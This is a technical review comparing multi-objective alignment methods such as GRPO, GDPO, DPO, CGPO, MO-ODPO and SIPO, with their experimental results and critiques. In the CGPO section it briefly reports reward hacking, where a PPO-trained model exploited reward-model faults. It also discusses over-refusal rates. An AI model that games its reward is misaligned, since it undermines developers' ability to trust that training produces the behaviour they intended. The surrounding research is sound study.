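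In a GRPO group of two responses with different rewards, the advantages carry the same information as a preference label. They are always +0.71 and −0.71, whether the better response leads by 0.1 or by 10. GRPO needs larger groups to distinguish narrow wins from wide ones. It also learns nothing from a group in which every response has the same reward, a limit it shares with DPO.

DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, but a GRPO advantage depends only on the rewards in the group. GRPO therefore keeps raising the probability of a good response just as strongly until clipping stops it or the model's other responses receive similar rewards.

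### What a summed reward loses

Developers with several objectives commonly add the rewards and run GRPO on the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, shows that this discards information. Suppose two responses each earn 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. The table compares their advantages under GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and the paper's proposed remedy.

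| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.0, +1.0 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

Under GRPO, a response that beats its rival on both counts gets the same advantage as one that beats it on a single count. Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse. Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately within the group and only then adds the results:

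$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

A final normalisation across the whole batch of prompts keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards.

GDPO does not help when objectives conflict directly and have equal weights. The paper gives an example with three responses that earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each response's total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing, and the paper claims that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, at (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), but they cancel when added. The same cancellation happens with loss weighting on a conflicting pair at the start of training.

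Normalising each reward separately can also change which response wins. In the earlier example, the detailed response leads the cautious one by 6 on helpfulness and trails by 2 on safety, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the group contains only these two responses, GRPO on the weighted sum favours the detailed response because its sum is 1.2 higher. GDPO first normalises both rewards to ±0.71, so the detailed response's advantage becomes $0.4\times0.71-0.6\times0.71=-0.14$ and the update favours the cautious response. Like loss weighting, GDPO here counts which response wins on each reward but ignores by how much. In larger groups the other responses give each reward a meaningful scale, but GDPO still doesn't optimise the weighted-sum reward in general.

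### GDPO's results

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. On the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. The smaller model produced no correctly formatted answers when the division was omitted, although the table above makes that look like a simple fix. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so part of GDPO's advantage may come from putting the two on the same scale.

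The mathematics experiment avoids that complication because both rewards were either 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, followed by the percentage of answers over the token limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8, 91.5 | 23.1, 10.8 | 29.4, 6.5 |
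| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4, 85.6 | 50.2, 2.1 | 53.1, 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7, 71.3 | 54.6, 2.5 | 56.9, 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, length reward for correct answers only | 55.4, 85.6 | 53.3, 29.2 | 57.7, 12.3 |

Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in 10, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is better supported for length than for accuracy. With the ordinary length reward, neither method matched the accuracy the models had on AIME before training.

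The same experiment weakens one argument for reinforcement learning. Changing a reward's weight is easy, but doing so may not change the model's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem, and both algorithms had maximised the length reward within about 100 steps.

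Giving the length reward only when the answer is correct worked better. With this rule, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy above its starting level, as the last row shows, and later changes to the weight had more predictable effects. A plain weighted sum of correctness and length cannot express this rule. DPO could also use the rule to label one of two answers as chosen.

A third experiment, on programming, added a reward for code that runs without errors. With all three rewards, GDPO's pass rates were within one point of GRPO's on four benchmarks, but its code had fewer errors and exceeded the length limit less often.

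Other groups soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, *APE* (2026) to improve prompts for image generators, and *JudgePanel* (2026) to train an AI judge. The main experiments in the Nvidia paper compare GDPO only with versions of GRPO, so they help a developer who has already chosen reinforcement learning but don't provide evidence that it beats DPO.

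### Meta's comparison of CGPO, PPO and DPO

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared CGPO with DPO and PPO by fine-tuning a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, user engagement, and harmful requests. All the methods drew on the same preference datasets. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a single reward model built from all of them. CGPO used three reward models and a set of judges, which were programs or language models that checked for wrong answers, failed unit tests, false claims, unsafe content and needless refusals.

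CGPO has several versions. The policy-gradient version works much like GRPO, but it compares each response with a stored baseline response to the same prompt. Its reward is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y))$, where $\bar y$ is the baseline, but if any judge rejects the response, the reward is zero however high the score. An accepted response that scores 1 above the baseline gets a reward of 0.73, and one that scores 6 above gets 0.998. The online DPO version builds a preference pair from the highest-scoring response that every judge accepted and the lowest-scoring one that was rejected. Results are in per cent.

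| Measure | DPO | PPO | CGPO, policy gradient | CGPO, online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 16.8 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 79 | 81 | 83 | 70 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 45 | 46 | 48 | 46 |
| Programming (MBPP, no examples) | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 51 |
| Programming (HumanEval, no examples) | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 57 |
| Safety violations (lower is better) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
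| False refusals (lower is better) | 17 | 12 | 4 | 24 |

PPO clearly beat DPO on the two chat benchmarks but failed almost completely on two programming tests. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit faults in the reward model. The same PPO model solved 62 per cent of the MBPP problems when the prompt included four worked examples, so it had not lost the ability to program. Fresh samples make reward hacking easier, because a model that writes its own training responses can find text that a faulty reward model overrates.

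The judges prevented the collapse. When Xu and colleagues removed them from the policy-gradient version, its scores on those programming tests began to fall after about 180 steps, much as PPO's had. But the judges also gave CGPO information that DPO and PPO never received, including whether an answer was right and whether code passed its tests. CGPO did better as a complete system, but the comparison doesn't establish that its training algorithm is better. Compute use is also hard to compare, because DPO ran for 14,000 steps on stored pairs while the other methods ran for 600 steps with newly written responses.

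The abstract's claim of consistent superiority also leaves out a trade-off. The policy-gradient version refused far fewer harmless requests than DPO, but it had the highest rate of safety violations of any method tested. The online DPO version had the fewest violations but refused the most harmless requests.

### Online DPO with several objectives

Explicit rewards and fresh samples do not require a reinforcement learning update. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, combine both with the ordinary DPO loss. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats the following steps:

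1. Draw random objective weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and write them at the start of the prompt.
2. Have the current model write two responses.
3. Score both with one reward model per objective and compute each weighted sum.
4. Label the response with the higher sum as chosen and the other as rejected.
5. Update the model with the DPO loss.

Because the weighted rewards are added before labelling, the response with the higher total is labelled as chosen. In the running example, that is the detailed response; loss weighting got this example wrong. The weights are part of the prompt, so a user can change them after training, and one model replaces the series of models that MODPO would need. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) also puts the weights in the prompt, with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

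The experiments used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic HH and a set of Reddit summaries. The most useful baseline is a version of P-MORL that, like MO-ODPO, puts the weights in the prompt and learns from fresh samples, with the same reward models. It trains with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, and both methods ran for two passes over the data. MO-ODPO had the better Pareto front on both tasks and with both model sizes. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, MO-ODPO's responses also beat those of every baseline in the comparison by 3 to 15 percentage points, with the narrowest lead over P-MORL.

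MO-ODPO did not dominate the baseline that averages the parameters of models trained with online DPO on one objective each. That baseline scored highest on the individual objectives, although its compromises between them were worse. MO-ODPO's results also depend on how the objective weights are drawn during training. On Anthropic HH, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summaries, drawing mostly even weights produced a model that behaved nearly the same at every weight setting.

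Gupta and colleagues did not run MODPO or ordinary DPO on stored responses. Their results support using the DPO loss on fresh samples but don't measure how much the fresh samples contribute.

### Explicit rewards without fresh samples

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu tested the opposite combination. They first called their method Hybrid Preference Optimization and later renamed it Unified Preference Optimization (UPO). *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) uses the old name for an unrelated method that combines stored preferences with online exploration.

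UPO adds a term for auxiliary rewards to an existing preference loss and trains on stored responses. Let $R(x,y)$ be the total auxiliary reward of a response, $V(x)$ an estimate of the usual reward for that prompt, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ settings that control the strength of the new term. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pref}}-\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\big(R(x,y)-V(x)\big)\Big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

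With $\alpha/\beta=2$, a response that scores 0.5 above the usual level has a weight of 2.7 and one that scores 0.5 below has a weight of 0.37. The new term is a form of supervised fine-tuning that gives more weight to responses with high rewards. It never lowers a response's probability directly, because the weights are always positive.

The main experiments used five models of 1.4 to 13 billion parameters, with reading level and safety as auxiliary objectives. Badrinath and colleagues chose KTO for the preference loss. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses with the chosen responses in the data. The safety column gives the share of safety checks on which a model did worse than the chosen response, measured on the 10 per cent of prompts most likely to cause trouble. Reading level is a score from 0 to 1.

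| Training | GPT-4 Turbo win rate (%) | Safety failures (%) | Reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 29.4 | 36.2 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 22.4 | 50.2 | 0.31 |
| MODPO | 22.1 | 46.8 | 0.32 |
| KTO | 20.2 | 45.7 | 0.27 |
| UPO (KTO with auxiliary rewards) | 32.3 | 28.2 | 0.51 |
| Offline PPO | 31.7 | 36.6 | 0.40 |
| Offline PPO with auxiliary rewards | 29.4 | 37.1 | 0.41 |

UPO did far better than KTO on every measure, but explicit rewards may not be the reason. KTO and DPO had made the models worse than supervised fine-tuning alone, and on the three smaller models their answers were often five or ten times as long as UPO's. In reading level, nearly all of UPO's advantage over KTO comes from recovering what KTO had lost. UPO's new term also resembles supervised fine-tuning. The main comparison doesn't include a version of UPO that weights all responses equally, which would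 separate the effect of this term from the effect of the rewards.

The other rows suggest that the form of the loss mattered a great deal. Adding the auxiliary rewards to offline PPO barely changed safety or reading level, while MODPO, which adds them to DPO as an offset, reduced safety failures by 3.4 points. Badrinath and colleagues partly attribute these results to the data. In 22 per cent of the pairs, the chosen response was less safe than the rejected one, and in 54 per cent it was harder to read. MODPO handles such pairs poorly, as the earlier example with a large safety difference showed.

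### Which ingredient made the difference

These experiments give five comparisons in which much of the setup stays the same. In the table, "scores" means that the size of the reward affects the update, and "labels" means that only which response won affects it.

| Comparison | Main difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UPO and KTO | Auxiliary rewards on stored responses | Large gain, partly from added fine-tuning |
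| Offline PPO with and without auxiliary rewards | Auxiliary rewards on stored responses | Little change |
| PPO and DPO in the CGPO study | Reward model and fresh samples together | PPO ahead on chat, near zero on two programming tests |
| MO-ODPO and P-MORL | Labels or scores, both on fresh samples | Labels ahead |
| CGPO's online DPO and policy gradient | Labels or scores, both on fresh samples | Scores ahead on most benchmarks |

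The last two results conflict. When the compared methods used the same rewards and fresh samples, the DPO loss did better in Google's experiment and worse in Meta's. Meta's online DPO scored about the same as ordinary DPO on chat and programming and 9 points lower on instruction following, even though it had fresh samples and the judges' verdicts. The conflict could come from differences in model size, tasks or how the studies build pairs. For example, Meta's tasks included answers that a program could check, while Google's experiment used only learned reward models.

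Meta's third version discards responses that fail a check and trains the model to imitate the best of the rest, giving more weight to those that beat the baseline by more. It uses neither the DPO loss nor a policy gradient on failed responses, yet it scored higher than any other version on AlpacaEval 2 (43.2 per cent) and Arena-Hard (36.8 per cent). Choosing which fresh responses to learn from may therefore matter as much as choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning.

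None of the five comparisons changes only the source of the responses while keeping the rewards and the loss the same, so they do not measure the value of fresh samples on their own.

### What open developers do

Open training reports from 2025 and 2026 show developers using DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI took the best DPO versions of its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and trained them further with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems. The larger model initially did worse in mathematics than an earlier development version, so the developers gave it two more rounds of reinforcement learning.

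In *Olmo 3* (2025), both the reasoning and the instruction-following models go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The developers also trained a separate line of models with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the October report on an open Swiss model family, reverses the order and puts DPO after reinforcement learning. At that point the 8-billion-parameter model gets only online DPO, while the 70-billion-parameter model gets ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset and then online DPO. The report credits the ordinary DPO stage with improving the larger model's abilities across the board. The prompts for both stages come from a dataset built for Olmo and cover safety, chat, reasoning, code and mathematics.

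Three reports from two groups are too few to establish a general trend, and a gain from one stage does not show what the other stage would have achieved in its place. Meta's study offers some direct evidence on the order of the stages. CGPO did better on nearly every benchmark when it started from a model with a short round of DPO than when it started from supervised fine-tuning alone. Starting from a fully trained DPO model gave higher scores at first but no better final result, and several scores declined late in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that heavy DPO training leaves too little variety in the model's responses for further exploration.

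### A comparison that would settle the matter

A fair test would begin with one model, one set of prompts and one pool of labels for each objective. Researchers would train a reward model for each objective on those labels, then compare four ways of using them:

1. DPO on the stored pairs, with labels from the original judgements.
2. DPO on the same pairs, with new labels from the weighted sum of the reward models.
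3. DPO on fresh pairs, with labels from the same weighted sum.
4. GRPO on fresh responses, with the weighted sum itself as the reward.

Comparing methods 1 and 2 would measure the effect of explicit rewards, comparing 2 and 3 the effect of fresh samples, and comparing 3 and 4 the effect of the reinforcement learning update. If the researchers also used unit tests or AI judges, methods 2 to 4 would all need access to the same verdicts. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem with the CGPO comparison.

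The methods should be compared at equal compute because generating fresh samples takes a lot of it. Badrinath and colleagues estimate that on-policy methods use over three times as much compute as DPO. The total should include generating and scoring responses, training the reward models and searching for good settings. A developer using DPO could use the compute saved to do more training runs or to have the reward models label more stored responses.

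The researchers would run each method with several objective weights and random seeds, then compare the Pareto fronts. People, or at least judges not used in training, would have to rate the responses on each objective, because the fourth method optimises the reward models most directly and so has the most opportunity to exploit their faults.

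## Whether to keep pairs on which the objectives disagree

Changing the loss, the gradients or the training algorithm leaves the preference pairs as they are. Some researchers think the pairs are the real problem, especially those on which the objectives conflict, and would remove or replace the conflicting ones. Others argue that these pairs contain the information about trade-offs that a model most needs.

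### Evidence that conflicting pairs do harm

Li and colleagues counted 54 per cent of BeaverTails pairs as conflicting. They found lower rates in HelpSteer: 11.86 per cent with three objectives, 15.89 per cent with four and 17.94 per cent with five. The rate rises with the number of objectives because a pair counts as conflicting if any two objectives disagree.

To test the effect of conflicting pairs, they drew training sets of equal size in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the pairs conflicted. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness for BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity for HelpSteer. They trained Alpaca 7B on each set with MODPO and with DPO soups. The Pareto front fell as the share of conflicts rose, on both datasets and with both methods. The drop was largest for helpfulness and harmlessness. With 90 per cent conflicts, DPO soups did little better than Alpaca 7B before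 this training. A partial repeat with Llama 2 7B gave the same pattern.

Fewer conflicts also had a cost, because the fronts became narrower and changing the objective weights made less difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the data had become less varied, but the batch calculation in the section on gradients offers a simpler explanation. There, $a$ was the contribution of agreeing pairs to the first training step and $b$ that of conflicting pairs. The helpfulness model in a DPO soup starts in the direction $a+b$ and the safety model in the direction $a-b$. Averaging them with the objective weights gives

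$$w_1(a+b)+w_2(a-b)=a+(w_1-w_2)\,b$$

As with loss weighting, the conflicting pairs cancel when the weights are equal. If they make up 90 per cent of the data, only the remaining 10 per cent moves the averaged model. If there are no conflicts, $b$ is zero and the two objectives have identical labels, so both models learn the same thing and no choice of weights changes the balance. The formula describes only the start of training, but it predicts both the lower and the narrower fronts.

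Because the sets in the test are all the same size, raising the share of conflicting pairs also lowers the number of agreeing ones. In a set of 1,000 pairs, going from 0 to 90 per cent conflicts cuts the number of agreeing pairs from 1,000 to 100. The result is good evidence that an agreeing pair is worth more than a conflicting one, but it does not show that a developer with 100 agreeing and 900 conflicting pairs should delete the 900.

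### Writing a response that wins on every objective

Li and colleagues do not recommend deletion either, since it would cost BeaverTails more than half its data. Their method, SIPO, looks for a new response that beats both originals on every objective:

1. Train one DPO model per objective.
2. For each conflicting pair, combine the models' token predictions at several objective weights and generate a response at each.
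3. Have the models list each response's faults and rewrite it.
4. Score the candidates with the implicit rewards of the DPO models and of several averaged models. Keep those that beat both originals on every score, and choose the one with the highest average.
5. Train again with DPO, using the new response as chosen and each original as rejected. An extra term raises the new response's probability directly.

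SIPO produced 2,102 new responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs and 369 from 582 conflicting HelpSteer pairs. Its Pareto fronts lay outside those of MODPO, DPO soups and loss weighting on both datasets. On BeaverTails, the paper reports average gains of 2.1 in the helpfulness reward and 3.0 in the harmlessness reward.

Li and colleagues found no improvement when they applied the method to pairs on which the objectives agree. This suggests that the gains do not come simply from further training on the model's own responses.

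However, the new responses did not always meet their definition. On BeaverTails, separate reward models rated them much safer than the safer original responses but about 12 per cent less helpful than the more helpful original responses. The filter had accepted them because it relied on the DPO models' implicit rewards. On HelpSteer, the new responses were better on both objectives.

### Selecting pairs on which the objectives agree

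*Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a pair reward-consistent if the chosen response has the higher reward on every objective. It proves that on such a pair, adding a second objective to a method like MODPO does not conflict with the first. The proof covers one pair at a time, so it cannot guarantee that the model improves on every objective.

Their first experiment tests deletion directly. They took a model already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on UltraFeedback, using all the pairs, only the consistent ones or only the inconsistent ones. The harmless rate is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, and the win rate compares its answers to ordinary requests with those of the original fine-tuned model.

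| Helpfulness training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| All pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12 | 74.12 |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96 | 43.35 |

Deleting the inconsistent pairs protected harmlessness but gave up most of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset may be the cause. But training on the inconsistent pairs alone, which is also a smaller dataset, produced the largest gain in helpfulness. These pairs evidently contain much of what a model learns about helpfulness from UltraFeedback, along with what makes it less safe.

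In the proposed remedy, Reward Consistency Sampling, the model writes eight new responses to each prompt, and reward models score these and the two original responses on every objective. The method discards every pair on which the objectives disagree. From the remaining pairs, it keeps the one with the largest gap on the new objective if the developer is adding one objective to a trained model, or the largest gap in the weighted sum if the developer is training on all objectives together.

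*Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the study, reports an average improvement of 23.07 percentage points over the original data when training on both objectives at once. The comparison in the second row also uses sampled responses, but it pairs those with the highest and lowest average reward, whether or not the objectives agree.

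| Method | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 56.15 | 71.05 |
| DPO on the highest and lowest average reward | 94.03 | 70.06 |
| DPO with Reward Consistency Sampling | 96.34 | 77.01 |
| MODPO | 69.42 | 75.03 |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00 | 69.06 |

About four fifths of the improvement appears in the second row, where the objectives did not have to agree. Sampling and scoring new responses therefore seems to matter more than excluding conflicts, although consistency sampling still came first on both measures. The result is more convincing because the graders were not the reward models that selected the pairs.

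When Xu and colleagues added helpfulness to an already harmless model using HelpSteer2, the agreement rule looked more like a trade-off. It raised the harmless rate from 70.00 to 84.15 per cent but lowered the helpfulness win rate from 69.56 to 62.85. They also found that mixing in a small share of slightly inconsistent pairs, such as 5 to 10 per cent, could improve helpfulness while reducing harmlessness only slightly. Above 20 per cent, harmlessness could fall below that of competing methods.

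Strict agreement also becomes rarer as the number of objectives grows. If five objectives were independent, all five would agree on only one pair in 16. Real objectives are usually correlated, so the share is higher, but a developer may still have to generate many responses to find a suitable pair.

### Choosing which objective to ask about

Vu and colleagues take the opposite view, that some conflicts are worth paying to label. Their method, OGC-DPO, is a form of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that annotators label. It treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate question, so annotators might judge which of two responses is safer without judging which is more helpful.

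For a given pair, let $q=\sigma(z)$ be the chance, according to the trained model's implicit rewards, that the first response is better. Let $p_k$ be the estimated chance that a judge of objective $k$ would prefer it. A small model for each objective supplies this estimate, having learned from earlier labels. The score of a question is

$$u_k=|q-p_k|\,\sqrt{\phi^\top V_k^{-1}\phi}$$

The first factor measures how strongly the label is expected to change the model. It comes from the slope of the DPO loss, which averages $q-p_k$ over the two possible labels. The second factor measures how new that change would be. The vector $\phi$ is the direction in which the pair would move the model's parameters, compressed and rescaled to length one. The matrix $V_k$ records the directions that earlier labels for objective $k$ have covered. It starts as the identity matrix, and each selected question adds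 $(q-p_k)^2\phi\phi^\top$.

Suppose $q=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ for helpfulness and $p_2=0.2$ for safety. At first the helpfulness question scores 0.4 and the safety question 0.3, so OGC-DPO selects the helpfulness question. Each similar helpfulness question lowers the score of the next one. After five of them the score is $0.4/\sqrt{1+5\times0.16}=0.298$, which is lower than the safety question's 0.3, so OGC-DPO selects the safety question.

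The formula favours conflicting pairs even though it has no explicit term for conflict. No single value of $q$ can match both 0.9 and 0.2, so at least one gap is always 0.35 or more. If both objectives had $p_k=0.9$, both gaps would be zero at $q=0.9$.

Vu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF (two objectives), UltraFeedback (four) and HelpSteer (five). In each of six rounds, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs. The method then collected 300 labels per round, or 1,800 in total, and chose the first round's questions at random. Reward models supplied the labels and later graded the results. Training used DPO with RACO's clipped update and equal objective weights.

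The table compares the average reward after random selection and after OGC-DPO. The PKU-SafeRLHF scores come from a different reward model and are on a different scale from the others.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.37, 10.72 | 79.69, 80.01 | 69.46, 69.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.27, 8.71 | 78.05, 78.70 | 69.38, 69.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.42, 9.66 | 75.22, 75.46 | 67.86, 67.97 |

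OGC-DPO had a higher average than every method it was compared with in all nine settings, and those methods included two others that use active learning. Conflicting pairs made up 50 to 60 per cent of the pairs it selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29 to 44 per cent on UltraFeedback and 58 to 80 per cent on HelpSteer.

Vu and colleagues then restricted the method to pairs on which the objectives agree, keeping the budget the same. Average reward fell in all nine settings. The drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen and Llama, and small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

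The agreement across settings is impressive, but the labelling procedure weakens six of the nine results. The reward-model annotator labels the first response as better with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the first response's raw score minus the second's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, raw differences often reach 5 or 10, so the higher-scoring response nearly always gets the label. The UltraFeedback and HelpSteer figures above are raw scores multiplied by 100, so a lead of 5 points is a raw difference of only 0.05, and the better response gets the label just 51 per cent of the time. In one published example, one model says that a banana is clothing and another gives a correct answer that scores 51 points higher for helpfulness, yet the correct answer would get the label only 62 per cent of the time. Many labels on these two datasets were therefore nearly random, and the case for keeping conflicting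 pairs rests mainly on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The paper also distinguishes informative conflicts from uninformative ones. In an informative conflict, a user asks for help with a phishing website. One response only refuses, while the other also offers advice on collecting data legitimately. The second scores 16.87 higher for helpfulness and 6.19 lower for harmlessness, so it clearly wins when the objectives are weighted equally. In an uninformative conflict, both responses refuse to give a senator's home address, in almost the same words. Their scores differ by 0.25 for helpfulness and 2.69 for harmlessness, in opposite directions.

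A rule that removes conflicting pairs would discard both of these. OGC-DPO does not reliably separate them either, because at a gap of 2.69 one refusal is still labelled the "safer" response 94 per cent of the time. Vu and colleagues built these examples from the final models' responses and do not report how many of the selected conflicts were informative.

### Predicting whether two objectives will conflict

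Conflicting pairs may be useful even to a developer who does not train on them, because their frequency could indicate whether two objectives will compete. If the objectives compete, users with different priorities need different models, but if they improve together, one model can serve everyone. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether the frequency of conflicting pairs predicts this by training MODPO models on seven pairs of objectives, each made up of helpfulness and another quality.

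Before MODPO training, Tsoi and Dönmez measured the conflict rate in the preference data and the correlation between scores on the two objectives. To get the correlation, they had the fine-tuned starting model answer 400 prompts and used a reward model to score the answers on both objectives. They then trained models at several objective weights and checked whether each beat the starting model on both objectives. The seven pairs of objectives gave eight settings because they trained the pair involving length twice, once for longer answers and once for shorter ones.

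| Second objective | Conflict rate (%) | Score correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 2.7 | 0.98 | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 6.7 | 0.91 | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 20.2 | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | 22.6 | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 77.4 | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 18.1 | 0.85 | None |
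| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 16.4 | 0.88 | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 19.2 | 0.81 | None |

The measurements worked well on HelpSteer, which has human scores. With a helpfulness weight of 0.1, training for correctness raised the average correctness score from 0.636 to 0.706 and the average helpfulness score from 0.621 to 0.702. Training for shorter answers produced a clear trade-off, in which models became more helpful but less concise as the helpfulness weight increased.

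On UltraFeedback, where the scores come from GPT-4, every model did worse than the starting model on the second objective at every weight. The correlation was more misleading here than the conflict rate. The conflict rates were close to that of complexity, which had improved together with helpfulness at only some weights.

Long, repetitive answers explain part of the failure. Some models trained on UltraFeedback averaged about 970 words per answer, and more than 95 per cent of their answers repeated a four-word phrase. Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with settings that discourage repetition, without retraining the models. Average length fell by 59 per cent on UltraFeedback and 49 per cent on HelpSteer. The HelpSteer scores hardly changed, but both UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which brought them much closer to the values predicted from the correlation.

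This does not establish that the objectives were compatible all along, because the new settings also changed the wording and content of the answers, and the same reward model graded both versions. The study also does not isolate the effect of human labels. It used only one dataset of each kind, and the HelpSteer models started from Llama 2 7B while the UltraFeedback models started from Alpaca 7B. But the GPT-4 scores follow length more closely than the human scores, so they may have encouraged long answers.

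The results also depended on the token limit used in training. The table uses a limit of 2,048 tokens, which keeps almost all the pairs. A limit of 512 discarded many more pairs and made the gains on correctness weaker and less consistent. The higher limit led to shorter answers on HelpSteer and longer ones on UltraFeedback.

To examine conflict more directly, Tsoi and Dönmez retrained MODPO's second-objective reward model on only the conflicting or only the agreeing pairs, leaving the helpfulness pairs unchanged. When the second objective was instruction following, training on the conflicting pairs nearly produced a trade-off. When it was conciseness, training on the agreeing pairs, where the more helpful response was also the shorter one, improved helpfulness at every weight but made answers less concise at higher helpfulness weights. The subsets differed in size and content, so these results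 do not isolate the effect of conflict. They also trained each model only once.

### Reusing models when a trade-off remains

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested two ways to avoid a new MODPO run for every weighting, using helpfulness and harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained models at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then tried to match models trained directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One method uses the existing model with the nearest weight. The other averages the parameters of the two neighbouring models, whereas DPO soups average models from opposite ends of the range. They also tried a smaller set, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, to see whether fewer models would be enough.

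The table shows the average distance from the directly trained model, so lower numbers are better. It leaves out the target of 0.5, which the smaller set already contains.

| Method | Gap in helpfulness score | Gap in harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Average of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Averaging neighbours came closest overall, with a combined gap of 1.14, compared with 1.69 for the nearest of six models. Tsoi and Dönmez detected no difference from direct training in 5 of 10 comparisons for averaging and 2 of 10 for the nearest model. But averaging missed the helpfulness score by a wide margin at a weight of 0.9, and the nearest model did badly at 0.1. A developer who needs a precise balance still has to train at the corresponding weight.

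### How both findings can hold

The SIPO and OGC-DPO tests both replace conflicting pairs with agreeing ones while keeping the amount of data fixed, but their results support opposite conclusions. The tests also differ in several other ways.

| | SIPO's conflict test | OGC-DPO's exclusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Stored | Written by the current model |
| Definition of conflict | Opposite labels | Opposite differences in reward-model score |
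| Labels on a conflicting pair | One for every objective | Only those the method requests |
| Selection | Fixed share of conflicts | Expected effect and novelty |
| Training method | DPO soups and MODPO | DPO with RACO's clipped update |
| Measure of success | Pareto front | Average reward at equal weights |

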